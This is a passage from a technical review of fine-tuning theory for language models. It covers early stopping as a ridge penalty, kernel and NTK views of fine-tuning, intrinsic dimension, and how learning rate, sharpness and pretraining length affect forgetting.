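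$$S_t^2\, d^2 + (1-S_t)^2\, v.$$

The first term is the squared bias, the part of the original error that training has not yet removed, so it shrinks as training continues. The second is the variance, which comes from noise the model has fitted and grows with more training.

### A far start and a near start

The error is lowest when $S_t = v/(d^2+v)$, which happens at

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(1 + d^2/v)}{-\ln(1-\eta\lambda)}.$$

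Take $\eta\lambda = 0.1$ and a noise variance of 0.01. A model that starts 1 away from the target should train for about 44 steps, and one that starts 0.1 away for about seven. These are the expected squared errors:

| Steps | Start 1 away | Start 0.1 away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0100 |
| 7 | 0.2315 | 0.0050 |
| 44 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

From the far start, stopping after seven steps would leave more than 20 times the minimum error, while training forever would leave only 1% more than the minimum. From the near start, unlimited training replaces the small original error with an equal amount of noise, so the error returns to its starting value of 0.01.

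The far start looks this safe only because the example has a single direction. Suppose we add 100 weak directions with $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, the same noise and nothing to learn. They contribute an error of 0.002 after 44 steps, but 1.0 with unlimited training. Most of the overfitting in such a model comes from weak directions late in training.

Each step here uses the whole training set, so a step is also an epoch. The number of epochs depends on $\eta\lambda$, so the seven in this example is not a prediction for a language model. With $\eta\lambda = 0.3$, training from the near start would take only two epochs.

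With more data, the noise in each direction averages out, so the best run is longer. Ten times as many examples reduce the noise variance to 0.001, and the best stopping times become about 66 steps for the far start and 23 for the near start. In ordinary training with small batches of a fixed size, ten times the data also means ten times as many updates per epoch. If we ignore the extra noise from small batches, the near start would then need about a third as many epochs as before. This fits the BERT experiments, where small datasets needed more epochs.

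### Early stopping as a penalty

Ridge regression limits overfitting by adding a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss. When training starts from a pretrained model, the natural version penalises distance from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f(x_i))^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the penalized solution leaves a fraction $\mu/(\lambda+\mu)$ of the gap unclosed. If we set the penalty to $\mu = 1/(\eta t)$, this fraction becomes $1/(1+\eta t\lambda)$, while gradient descent leaves about $e^{-\eta t\lambda}$. Both are close to 1 when $\eta t\lambda$ is small and close to 0 when it is large, so training for less time acts like using a stronger penalty.

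The match between early stopping and ridge regression isn't exact. In the near-start example, seven steps leave 48% of the gap and the corresponding ridge penalty leaves 59%. But *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that for infinitely small steps, the expected error of gradient descent is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with the matching penalty.

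*Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) shows that a ridge penalty matches early stopping exactly only if each parameter has its own penalty strength. Most fine-tuning uses the optimiser Adam, which gives every weight its own step size, so a single ridge penalty only roughly describes the effect of stopping early.

The effects of early stopping and a ridge penalty also overlap. In *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024), early stopping no longer helps once the ridge penalty is strong enough. A similar overlap may be one reason why Zhang and colleagues, in their work on BERT, saw no noticeable benefit from penalising distance from the pretrained weights, since a short run already keeps the weights close.

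### A stopping rule without a validation set

The formula for $t^*$ requires knowing how far the model is from the truth, and a real problem has many directions. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, found a rule that uses only the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and an estimate of the noise. Let $\tau$ be the sum of the step sizes so far, which is $\eta t$ if they are all equal, and let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance of a single label. They measure the complexity of the kernel by

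$$R(\varepsilon) = \Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(\lambda_i, \varepsilon^2)\Big]^{1/2}$$

and stop just before the first step at which

$$R(1/\sqrt{\tau}) > \frac{1}{2e\sigma\tau},$$

where $e$ is 2.718. The rule is easier to read after squaring both sides and multiplying by $\sigma^2\tau$:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(1, \tau\lambda_i) > \frac{1}{4e^2\tau}.$$

The left side estimates how much noise the model has absorbed. Each direction with $\tau\lambda_i \geq 1$ counts in full, and weaker directions count in part. The right side is proportional to an upper limit on the error that training has not yet removed. As training continues, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so the rule stops training near the point where another step would add more error from noise than it removes.

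Raskutti and colleagues also define a critical radius, the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which $R(\varepsilon) \leq \varepsilon^2/(2e\sigma)$. They prove that, with high probability, the squared error at the stopping time is at most 12 times the square of this radius. If training continues past that time, a lower bound on the expected error grows. For several common kinds of kernel, no other method's worst-case error can shrink faster than that of early stopping as the dataset grows.

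In one simulation, they fitted a V-shaped function to 100 noisy points. The error reached its minimum by about step 20 and then rose. They also compared stopping rules on datasets of different sizes. With more than 50 points, their rule did better than holding out half of the data to decide when to stop. This comparison favours their rule, because they knew the target belonged to the kernel's class of functions. They note that holding out data may be more robust when this assumption is wrong.

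Later work also produced rules that don't need held-out data. Averyanov (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, proved a similar optimality result for a rule based on the discrepancy principle, which stops training when the training error falls to about the noise level. In simulations, the rule performed about as well as cross-validation.

### When fine-tuning behaves like a kernel method

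A neural network is not linear in its weights. But if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, we can approximate its output by

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

which is linear in them. The similarity of two inputs is then the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

$$k(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

Two inputs are similar if changing the weights affects the model's output for both in the same way.

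Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked whether this approximation describes real fine-tuning. They required that the linear approximation hold and that the gradients stay about the same throughout training. They proved that very wide models meet both conditions if an infinitely wide pretrained model, given a suitable prompt, would already solve the task perfectly. Their theory therefore assumes that fine-tuning starts very near the answer.

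They tested it on RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. A prompt turned each task into filling in a blank, for instance by adding "It was" to a film review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". They then compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that used the fixed kernel of the pretrained model. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples per label:

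| Task | Fine-tuning | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| AG News (news topics) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuning score on 12 of the 14 tasks. On eight of those, fine-tuning also showed both properties. The standard for the linear approximation was fairly lenient, since it only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues chose this threshold by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying measurements.

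The kernel's performance depended heavily on the prompt. On some tasks where it came within 3 percentage points of fine-tuning with a prompt, it fell up to 16 points behind when the researchers added a new classification layer instead. They suspect that poor prompts, such as the single colon used for TREC, explain several of the failures.

Another limit appears on AG News, where the kernel did well but the best fine-tuning runs with Adam did not behave like a kernel method. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have allowed the theory to apply, but that the rate that worked best was too large.

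The experiments didn't vary the length of training, and a kernel alone doesn't tell us when to stop.

### Sun and Raskutti's argument

Sun and Raskutti combine the NTK with the stopping rule from 2013. They consider a transformer of width $m$ that learns to predict a number by gradient descent on squared error over the whole dataset. Their argument has five steps.

1. **Linearise the model.** They prove that the fine-tuned model equals the linear approximation around the pretrained one plus a remainder that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. They don't assume that the pretrained model nearly solves the task. They prove instead that the weights of a very wide network stay close to their random starting values throughout pretraining and fine-tuning.
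2. **Shift the target.** Fine-tuning only has to learn the difference between the target function and the pretrained model, starting from zero. The size of this difference, measured in the norm that belongs to the kernel, is $C$.
3. **Find the critical radius.** This is now the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which $R(\varepsilon) \leq C^2\varepsilon^2/(2e\sigma)$. A smaller $C$ gives a larger radius and an earlier limit on training, $T_{\max}$.
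4. **Split the error.** The squared error after $t$ steps is at most $B_t^2 + V_t + D_t^2$. The first two terms are the bias and variance. The third comes from kernel drift, because the gradients of a real network change a little during training.
5. **Choose the stopping time.** Up to $T_{\max}$, the bias and variance together are at most $A/(\eta t)$ for some constant $A$, and the drift term is at most $g(t)$, which never decreases. The best stopping time minimises $A/(\eta t) + g(t)$.

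The second and fifth steps come from earlier work by the same researchers, *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (Sun and Raskutti, 2024). To measure how much a model relies on a particular input, they removed the input and briefly retrained the existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

The theory gives two reasons for stopping early. A good pretrained model is close to the target, so $C$ and $T_{\max}$ are both small. Longer training also lets the kernel drift further.

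At the best stopping time, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. If the $k$-th eigenvalue falls as $k^{-2\beta}$, the expected rate is

$$N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, for example, the error falls as $N^{-2/3}$, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as much data, compared with four times as much at the slower rate of $N^{-1/2}$.

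Sun and Raskutti's paper contains two slips that could confuse readers who want to apply it. In one passage, they write that the best stopping time comes from "maximizing" $A/(\eta t) + g(t)$. This is a bound on the error, so it should be minimised, as they do in the appendix and in their 2024 paper. They also give the matching ridge penalty as $\eta T$, where $T$ is the stopping time, but the analysis by Raskutti and colleagues implies $1/(\eta T)$. The printed formula would mean that longer training keeps the model closer to its pretrained weights. Neither slip affects the proof of the main theorem.

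The factor $C^2$ in the critical radius also seems too strong. Rescaling the 2013 rule for a target at distance $C$ gives $C$ instead. When eigenvalues fall as $k^{-2}$, the rescaled rule makes the stopping time proportional to $(C^2N/\sigma^2)^{2/3}$, so starting ten times closer to the target makes training about 22 times shorter. With $C^2$, it would be about 460 times shorter.

### How far the theory reaches

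In the theorem, starting near the target changes only the constants in the bound and the stopping time, so the theorem doesn't show that good pretraining improves the rate at which error falls with more data. It requires the pretrained model's average squared error on the fine-tuning data to stay bounded, and a poor model can meet that condition too.

The kernel norm can also be a misleading measure of distance, because it divides the squared gap along each direction by that direction's eigenvalue. A small gap can therefore count as a long distance if the eigenvalue is small. A model that needs to learn a few arbitrary facts might already make nearly correct predictions on average and still be far from the answer by this measure. This may be related to Gekhman and colleagues' finding that a model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones.

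The assumption about width is a more serious problem. If the weights stay close to their random starting values throughout pretraining, the kernel hardly changes either, so pretraining would move the model's predictions towards the answer without changing which patterns it learns easily. But one of the main reasons usually given for pretraining is that it gives a model useful internal features.

The experiments on BERT also suggest that a model's starting distance from the answer doesn't fully explain how long it needs to train. BERT learned faster from a small dataset after Zhang and colleagues replaced some of its pretrained top layers with random weights. In the linear theory, this could happen if the new weights gave the model a more suitable kernel. But Sun and Raskutti's theory doesn't allow pretraining to make the kernel worse.

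Kernel drift is a weak second reason for stopping early, because it vanishes as the network becomes infinitely wide, which is where the theory is most accurate. A network of ordinary width may drift a lot, but then the linear approximation is less reliable. The drift term also counts every change in the gradients as a possible source of error, even though some changes may help the model learn the task.

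The choice of squared error also matters, because it penalises predictions that overshoot their labels, so training settles on particular values. With cross-entropy, a model that already gives every training answer the highest probability can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. The theory might still help explain why validation loss starts rising early, as it did in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments on customer tasks, but it doesn't explain why response quality held up for six more epochs.

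Developers also can't use the theory to calculate a number of epochs. Sun and Raskutti acknowledge that the stopping time can't be computed in practice, because it depends on the unknown distance to the target, the noise level and the amount of kernel drift. They recommend stopping when validation loss hasn't improved for several checks. They expect their theoretical rule to do better, but in the 2013 simulations they cite as support, the kernel was known and the hold-out method set aside half of the data.

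### What the GPT-Neo experiments test

Sun and Raskutti test the predicted link between eigenvalues and the amount of data a task needs in experiments with GPT-Neo, a text-generating model with 1.3 billion weights. They never vary the length of training.

For each of six tasks, they computed the pretrained model's kernel on 100 random examples and estimated $\beta$, the rate at which its eigenvalues fall. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of different sizes. The theory predicts that tasks with a larger $\beta$ need fewer examples. For the three classification tasks, the estimates were 0.62 for Amazon reviews, 0.55 for MRPC and 0.51 for RTE. As predicted, Amazon reviews needed the fewest examples and RTE the most. The model came close to its best accuracy on Amazon reviews with fewer than 500 examples. The theory also predicted the correct order for three tasks on sentence similarity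 and relatedness.

The differences in $\beta$ seem too small to account for these results. By the formula, halving the error takes about 3.5 times as many examples for Amazon reviews and 3.9 times as many for RTE. A simpler explanation is that pretraining had already prepared the model much better for judging reviews than for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. That would still support the idea that starting near the answer helps, but make the eigenvalues less important. With only three tasks in each group, the predicted order would also come up by chance one time in six.

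The other experiment used task vectors, each of which is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Sun and Raskutti added the vectors from two tasks to the pretrained weights and got a model that did well on both. This is some evidence for the linear approximation, in which the effects of two weight changes add up. But adding the vectors worked even for tasks whose vectors were not close to perpendicular, where their theory makes no prediction, and the experiment gives no information about stopping times.

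### Do pretrained models need fewer epochs?

The most direct evidence on stopping times comes from an older paper, *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021). They trained models to write Python code, either from random weights or after pretraining on ordinary text, and stopped each run at its lowest held-out loss. On their smallest dataset, of 100,000 tokens, the pretrained models needed two to five times fewer epochs than models trained from scratch. On large datasets, both needed about the same number of epochs, between one and ten.

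We would expect the first result if pretrained models start nearer to the answer. Pretraining gave them a large advantage when data was scarce. For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining helped about as much as adding 1,000 times that amount of Python would have.

The example with one direction also predicts that the advantage in training time shrinks as data grows. With a noise variance of 0.01, the far start needs more than six times as many steps as the near one. With a variance of $10^{-6}$, it needs only 1.5 times as many (131 against 87). But in the stopping rule for many directions, which contains $(C^2N/\sigma^2)^{2/3}$, the ratio between the two stopping times is the same for every dataset size.

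Hernandez and colleagues warn that the learning-rate schedule may have distorted the results for small datasets. The learning rate was meant to rise over the first 3,000 updates, but training on these datasets ended before the rate peaked. At their batch size, a single update covered about 524,000 tokens, or five passes over the smallest dataset.

This problem may hide part of the effect. In the linear theory, the amount of training is the sum of the step sizes. If the learning rate rises steadily from zero, this sum grows with the square of the number of updates, so two to five times fewer epochs would mean 4 to 25 times less training. This is only a rough guide, because the models used Adam and may not have behaved linearly.

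Hernandez and colleagues also found an effect, which they call ossification, that doesn't fit the linear theory well. With very large datasets, small pretrained models ended up worse than small models trained from scratch, even after much more training. In a linear model with a fixed kernel, a bad start slows training, but enough training removes its effect in every direction the model can learn. The researchers didn't test whether better training settings would have prevented ossification.

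### Large models may stop early for another reason

Modern pretrained models are also very large, and size alone may shorten the best training run. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained 18 models on the same 100 million tokens of web text, starting from random weights rather than near the answer. The epoch with the lowest validation loss fell from 21 at 11 million weights to 6 at 680 million.

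The best number of epochs fell by a factor of about 2.1 for each tenfold increase in model size. If this trend held up to 8 billion weights, the best length would be about three epochs. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models of that size and found a similar limit, with validation loss beginning to rise after roughly two epochs. The comparison is speculative, because it goes far beyond the sizes that Yang and colleagues tested and ignores differences between the datasets. But it shows that a short best run isn't by itself evidence that a model started near its target.

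More data also lowered the best number of epochs, though more slowly. For a model with 85 million weights, it fell from 14 to 9 as the dataset grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The stopping rule predicts a decrease like this when the batch size is fixed. If eigenvalues fall as $k^{-2}$, three times as much data should allow about twice as many updates, and so about 30% fewer epochs. O'Neill and colleagues could easily have missed a change of that size when they tripled their dataset, because they compared only one, two and four epochs.

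Yang and colleagues also tested the variance part of the explanation by averaging the outputs of several models trained from different random weights. Averaging cancels some of the errors specific to each model without giving any of them a better start. The best stopping time moved later, as bias-variance theory predicts. According to their fitted trend, a group of four models should train for about 45% more epochs than a single model.

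Their mathematical theory describes a simpler, linear model that starts from zero weights and uses random features of the input. In the case they analyse most closely, with as many features as training examples, overfitting eventually increases the error even when the labels contain no noise. The theory doesn't explain the fall from 21 epochs to 6, and Yang and colleagues write that a quantitative link to language models would have to include feature learning and the behaviour of the optimiser. They ran each model size only once, with a constant learning rate.

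Researchers could separate the effect of starting near the answer from the effect of model size by fine-tuning one large model from several stages of pretraining, including its random starting weights, on the same small dataset. They would need to fine-tune each version for several different lengths, with a complete learning-rate schedule for each run. The best number of epochs should fall as pretraining brings the model closer to the task if Sun and Raskutti are right, but stay about the same if size is the main reason.

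## Theory: learning rate, sharpness and distance from the pretrained model

Early stopping limits how much noise a model absorbs, as do other parts of training. Many settings of the weights can fit the same fine-tuning examples, so two runs can reach the same training loss but produce models with different abilities. Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of these solutions rather than others without an explicit penalty in the loss. The starting point and the learning rate both contribute to it.

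### How the starting point matters

Suppose a model has two weights, and its only training example requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. Gradient descent on squared error changes both weights by equal amounts, so it goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and from (3, 0) to (2.5, −0.5). Both solutions fit the example perfectly, so further training changes neither. Each is the solution nearest to its starting point. A pretrained model can therefore keep knowledge that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover, because no gradient pushes the weights away from it.

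The learning rate doesn't affect the solution in this example, as long as it is low enough for training to converge. The same is true of any linear model trained to fit its data exactly by gradient descent on squared error. If the learning rate affects which solution a language model reaches, the cause must be something that a linear model lacks.

### How few directions fine-tuning needs

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how little of a model's freedom a task uses. They let the weights move only along $d$ random directions from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

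$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

Here $P$ is a fixed random projection, and training changes only $z$, a list of $d$ numbers. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ with which the model reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning scores 85%, the target is 76.5%.

RoBERTa-large has about 355 million weights, but its intrinsic dimension was only 207 on MRPC and 774 on QQP. QQP has about 100 times as many training examples, so intrinsic dimension depends much less on dataset size than one might expect. BERT-base, a smaller and weaker model, had intrinsic dimensions of 1,608 and 8,030 on the same tasks. When the researchers pretrained a model from scratch and tested it every 10,000 updates, its intrinsic dimension kept falling.

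A random set of 207 directions would almost never contain a good solution if good solutions were rare, so there must be many of them near the pretrained weights. This helps explain how a model can learn from a few thousand examples without fitting them in a way that fails on new ones. The 90% standard is lenient, though. If full fine-tuning scores 90% on a task with two labels, 81% is enough to meet it, and always giving the more common label already scores at least 50%.

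Developers also can't use low intrinsic dimension to decide when to stop training. Ordinary fine-tuning can move the weights in every direction, including many that the task doesn't need but that other abilities depend on.

### Lazy training and feature learning

A network can fit new data in two ways. In lazy training, its internal features barely change from pretraining, and it learns by combining them differently. The kernel approximation in the previous section describes this case. In feature learning, training changes the features themselves. The new features may suit the task better, but training can overwrite features that other tasks rely on. Real runs can fall anywhere between the two.

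A diagonal network is one of the simplest models that can do both. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by two weights, so its output is $\sum_i u_i v_i x_i$, and the effective weight on each input is $w_i = u_i v_i$. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss in $w_i$. With very small steps, each effective weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -(u_i^2+v_i^2)\,g_i, \qquad u_i^2+v_i^2=\sqrt{(u_i^2-v_i^2)^2+4w_i^2}.$$

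If the gap $u_i^2-v_i^2$ is large, the speed hardly depends on $w_i$, and the network learns like a linear model (the lazy case). If the gap is near zero, the speed is about $2|w_i|$. Weights near zero then barely move while large ones move fast, so training favours solutions that use few features.

Each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the gap by $1-\eta^2 g_i^2$. If the learning rate is ten times as large, the network needs about a tenth as many steps to make the same progress, but each step shrinks the gap about a hundred times as much. The gap therefore shrinks about ten times as much in total, so a large learning rate pushes the network towards feature learning.

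*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) imitates fine-tuning with a diagonal network that has 100 inputs. The pretrained weights used inputs 23 to 66, while the new task depended on inputs 0 to 45. There were fewer training examples than inputs, so many solutions fitted the data. The network learned the task with both small and large steps, but with large steps it moved further from its pretrained features and lost much of what it had stored for inputs that the task didn't need.

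### Language models at equal training loss

Rofin and colleagues found the same pattern in four language models with about 1 billion weights each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They fine-tuned each model at several learning rates on responses from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. The rates stayed constant after a short warmup, so unfinished schedules can't explain the results. The researchers measured general ability by averaging the models' accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

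All the models lost some general ability. At any given training loss, those trained with higher learning rates had lost more of it. A lower rate usually needs more updates to reach the same loss, so in this comparison the longer run can do less harm.

They also measured how far the internal features had moved. At a given layer, they found the $k$ directions in which the model's activations varied most, before and after fine-tuning. If the rows of $Q_{\text{base}}$ and $Q_{\text{FT}}$ are these directions, the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $Q_{\text{base}}Q_{\text{FT}}^\top$ are the cosines of the angles between the two sets, and the measure is the average angle:

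$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos(\sigma_i).$$

For instance, two planes that share a line and meet at 60 degrees have angles of 0 and 60 degrees, so the average angle is 30 degrees. At equal training loss, higher learning rates gave larger angles. The measure stays at zero even if training rearranges features within the same set of directions. But in Gemma 3, it agreed almost perfectly with a measure based on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into more interpretable features.

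When Rofin and colleagues used another dataset, Tülu 3, general ability dropped quickly at the start and then stayed about level while the training loss kept falling, so stopping a little earlier would have preserved almost no additional general ability.

These comparisons use training loss, so they don't show which learning rate gives the best assistant. Rofin and colleagues say they can't recommend how to balance forgetting against performance on held-out task examples.

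### Why smaller steps rotate the features less

To explain the pattern, Rofin and colleagues examined individual updates among the first 100. They moved the weights gradually from their values before an update to their values after it, and measured the loss and the angle along the way. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, while the loss fell more and more slowly because it curves upwards along the step. Doubling the size of a step therefore roughly doubles the angle but reduces the loss by less than twice as much.

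A simple version makes the cost visible. Suppose a step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta$ units of rotation and lowers the loss by $\eta - h\eta^2/2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The rotation for each unit of progress is then

$$\frac{1}{1-h\eta/2}.$$

If every update follows this curve, these are the costs of lowering the loss by 4.5 in total:

| Curvature | Step size | Loss reduction per update | Updates | Total rotation |
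|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 9 | 9.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.17 | about 26 | 5.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 18 | 18.0 |

The run with small steps makes more updates but rotates the features less. The formula contains only the product of curvature and step size, so starting from a more sharply curved point has the same effect as raising the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues also saw this in OLMo, where later pretraining checkpoints, which are sharper, overshot more at the same fine-tuning learning rate. Their features also rotated further for a step of a given size.

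The argument assumes that the rotations from successive updates add up rather than cancel. It also relies on averages from the start of training, and Rofin and colleagues don't show that the same curves hold after several epochs.

### Long pretraining is a separate problem

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that pretraining a model for longer can make it worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was better than the one from 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it scored about 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and about 2% lower on the science questions in ARC.

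Springer and colleagues varied the length of pretraining, not fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show that a third or an eighth epoch of fine-tuning does harm. They also didn't see the effect in the 7-billion-weight model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Rofin and colleagues attribute the effect to the learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the weights overshoot by more each time and leave the region. A learning rate of 0.1 rules out curvatures above 20, while 0.01 allows up to 200. Once the rate falls, training can settle in sharper regions, where a fine-tuning step of a given size does more damage. Language models are trained with Adam and noisy batches, so the exact limit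 may not apply to them.

For large models, Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In two models that held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, sharpness stayed level until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point.

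The timing suggests that learning rate decay increases sharpness, but a direct test did not confirm this. Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 updates, with and without decay, and found that sharpness was about the same in both runs and fell slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short and that a change in training data affected the result.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, provide better evidence that decay matters. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on several learning rate schedules, then tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each. The models without decay had a higher loss after pretraining, but after fine-tuning they beat the best of the decayed models by 0.3 to 1.1 points on average, and by 0.3 to 1.4 points across all six training setups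 in the paper. Comparing them with the best of several alternatives each time if anything favors the decayed models.

In the 1-billion-weight models, decay also raised sharpness two- to threefold. The correlation between sharpness and the score after fine-tuning was −0.71, based on only seven schedules. Yano and colleagues changed the schedule rather than sharpness directly, so something other than sharpness could explain the benefit.

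Learning rate decay is probably not the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues also pretrained small models for different lengths of time, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. The longer they pretrained a model, the more it degraded under the same amount of random noise or when fine-tuned at the same learning rate.

Their own theory uses a two-layer linear network of width $d$ that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also makes noise of variance $\gamma^2$ raise the loss by a further $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.1, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25 and adds back 0.05. Learning one of strength 0.05 lowers the loss by 0.0025 but adds back 0.005, so the network would do better without it. In this theory, longer pretraining eventually hurts even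 if the learning rate never changes.

### How far the weights move, and where

The two parts of the problem, how far fine-tuning moves the weights and how sharp the pretrained model is, appear together in a formula from Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on pretraining data rises by about

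$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of the change. Halving the distance cuts the damage to a quarter, while halving the curvature cuts it to a half. A long run in a flat direction can do less harm than a short run in a steep one.

Watts and colleagues compared the formula with the actual damage in models with 60 million weights. The formula was accurate when the fine-tuning learning rate was low but usually overestimated the damage when the rate was high, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

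They also pretrained models with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that computes each update from a nearby point where the loss is higher. When they fine-tuned 60-million-weight models on code to the same fine-tuning loss, the loss on pretraining data rose by 0.1 with the method and 0.5 without it. Using the method only in the last phase of training OLMo-2-1B reduced forgetting by 22% to 35% on three fine-tuning datasets, but not on a fourth, about music. In the controlled experiments with small models, fine-tuning lasted at most one epoch, so these results don't show how forgetting grows over several epochs.

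Distance alone is a poor measure of harm. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pairs of models that were identical except for a small change to one model's weights. They then measured the distance between the two fine-tuned models and how much the loss rose along the straight line between their weights. Such a rise is a sign that the models reached different kinds of solution. The two measures rose together in small image models but showed little or no relationship in fine-tuned language models.

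How far a model has to move also depends on what it learned in pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on facts about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. They then taught each model a new geometric task on cities from the same region and tested it on cities from different regions. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the cross-region test ranged from 7% to 50%.

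The models that moved least from their starting point tended to generalise best, with a correlation of −0.40. But holding a model close to its start didn't fix poor features. When Yang and Park penalised changes to the internal features, models with poor ones could no longer learn even the familiar version of the task. Ordinary fine-tuning had let them fit it by rewriting those features, and the median accuracy on that version had been 89%. The setting is artificial, but it shows that a model can score highly on data similar to its training data and still have learned a poor solution.

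### Flatness after fine-tuning

The studies of pretraining measure how sharp a model is before fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues asked whether a model's sharpness after fine-tuning is related to its quality. They measured sharpness as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of tokens sampled from the model, which approximates the total curvature when the model fits the data well. A lower value means a flatter solution.

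Among the one-epoch runs on customer tasks, flatter models did not reliably get higher task scores. Flatness tracked task scores less closely than validation loss did in all four combinations of model and method, and in one combination sharper models did better. In pairs of runs with almost the same loss, the flatter model had the higher task score in 57% to 77% of cases, depending on the combination, so flatness may have a small effect.

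Flatness had a clearer link with general ability. These are the rank correlations with sharpness:

| Comparison | General instruction-following (IFEval) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one to eight epochs, at fixed loss | −0.19 | +0.34 |
| Eight models trained with two optimisers | −0.71 | – |

In the epoch experiment, sharper models tended to do better on the task and worse on general instructions. We would expect this if long training improves the first and worsens the second, but the correlations account for only about 12% and 4% of the variation in ranks, respectively.

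The larger correlation comes from a comparison of AdamW, the usual optimiser, with Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Muon gave a flatter model and a higher IFEval score on all four datasets. The IFEval gain averaged 0.09, and task scores were about the same. With eight independent models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual significance test, and these eight are not independent because they form four pairs, one per dataset. Muon could also preserve general ability for some reason other than flatness.

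### What each theory predicts for longer fine-tuning

The table compares these explanations with two from earlier sections, early stopping in a nearly linear model and growing overconfidence.

| Explanation | Validation loss | Task score | General ability | Fit with observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping in a nearly linear model | Falls, then rises as the model fits noise | Gets worse along with the loss | No prediction | Fits the early loss minimum on customer tasks, but not the task scores that held up for six more epochs |
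| Growing overconfidence | Rises when confident errors outweigh better predictions | Can hold or improve | No prediction | Fits the split between loss and score in BERT classifiers, customer tasks and long reasoning |
| Few directions needed | No turning point | Gets close to its best with little data | No prediction | Fits quick learning on small tasks, but doesn't explain why reasoning models gained from 16 epochs |
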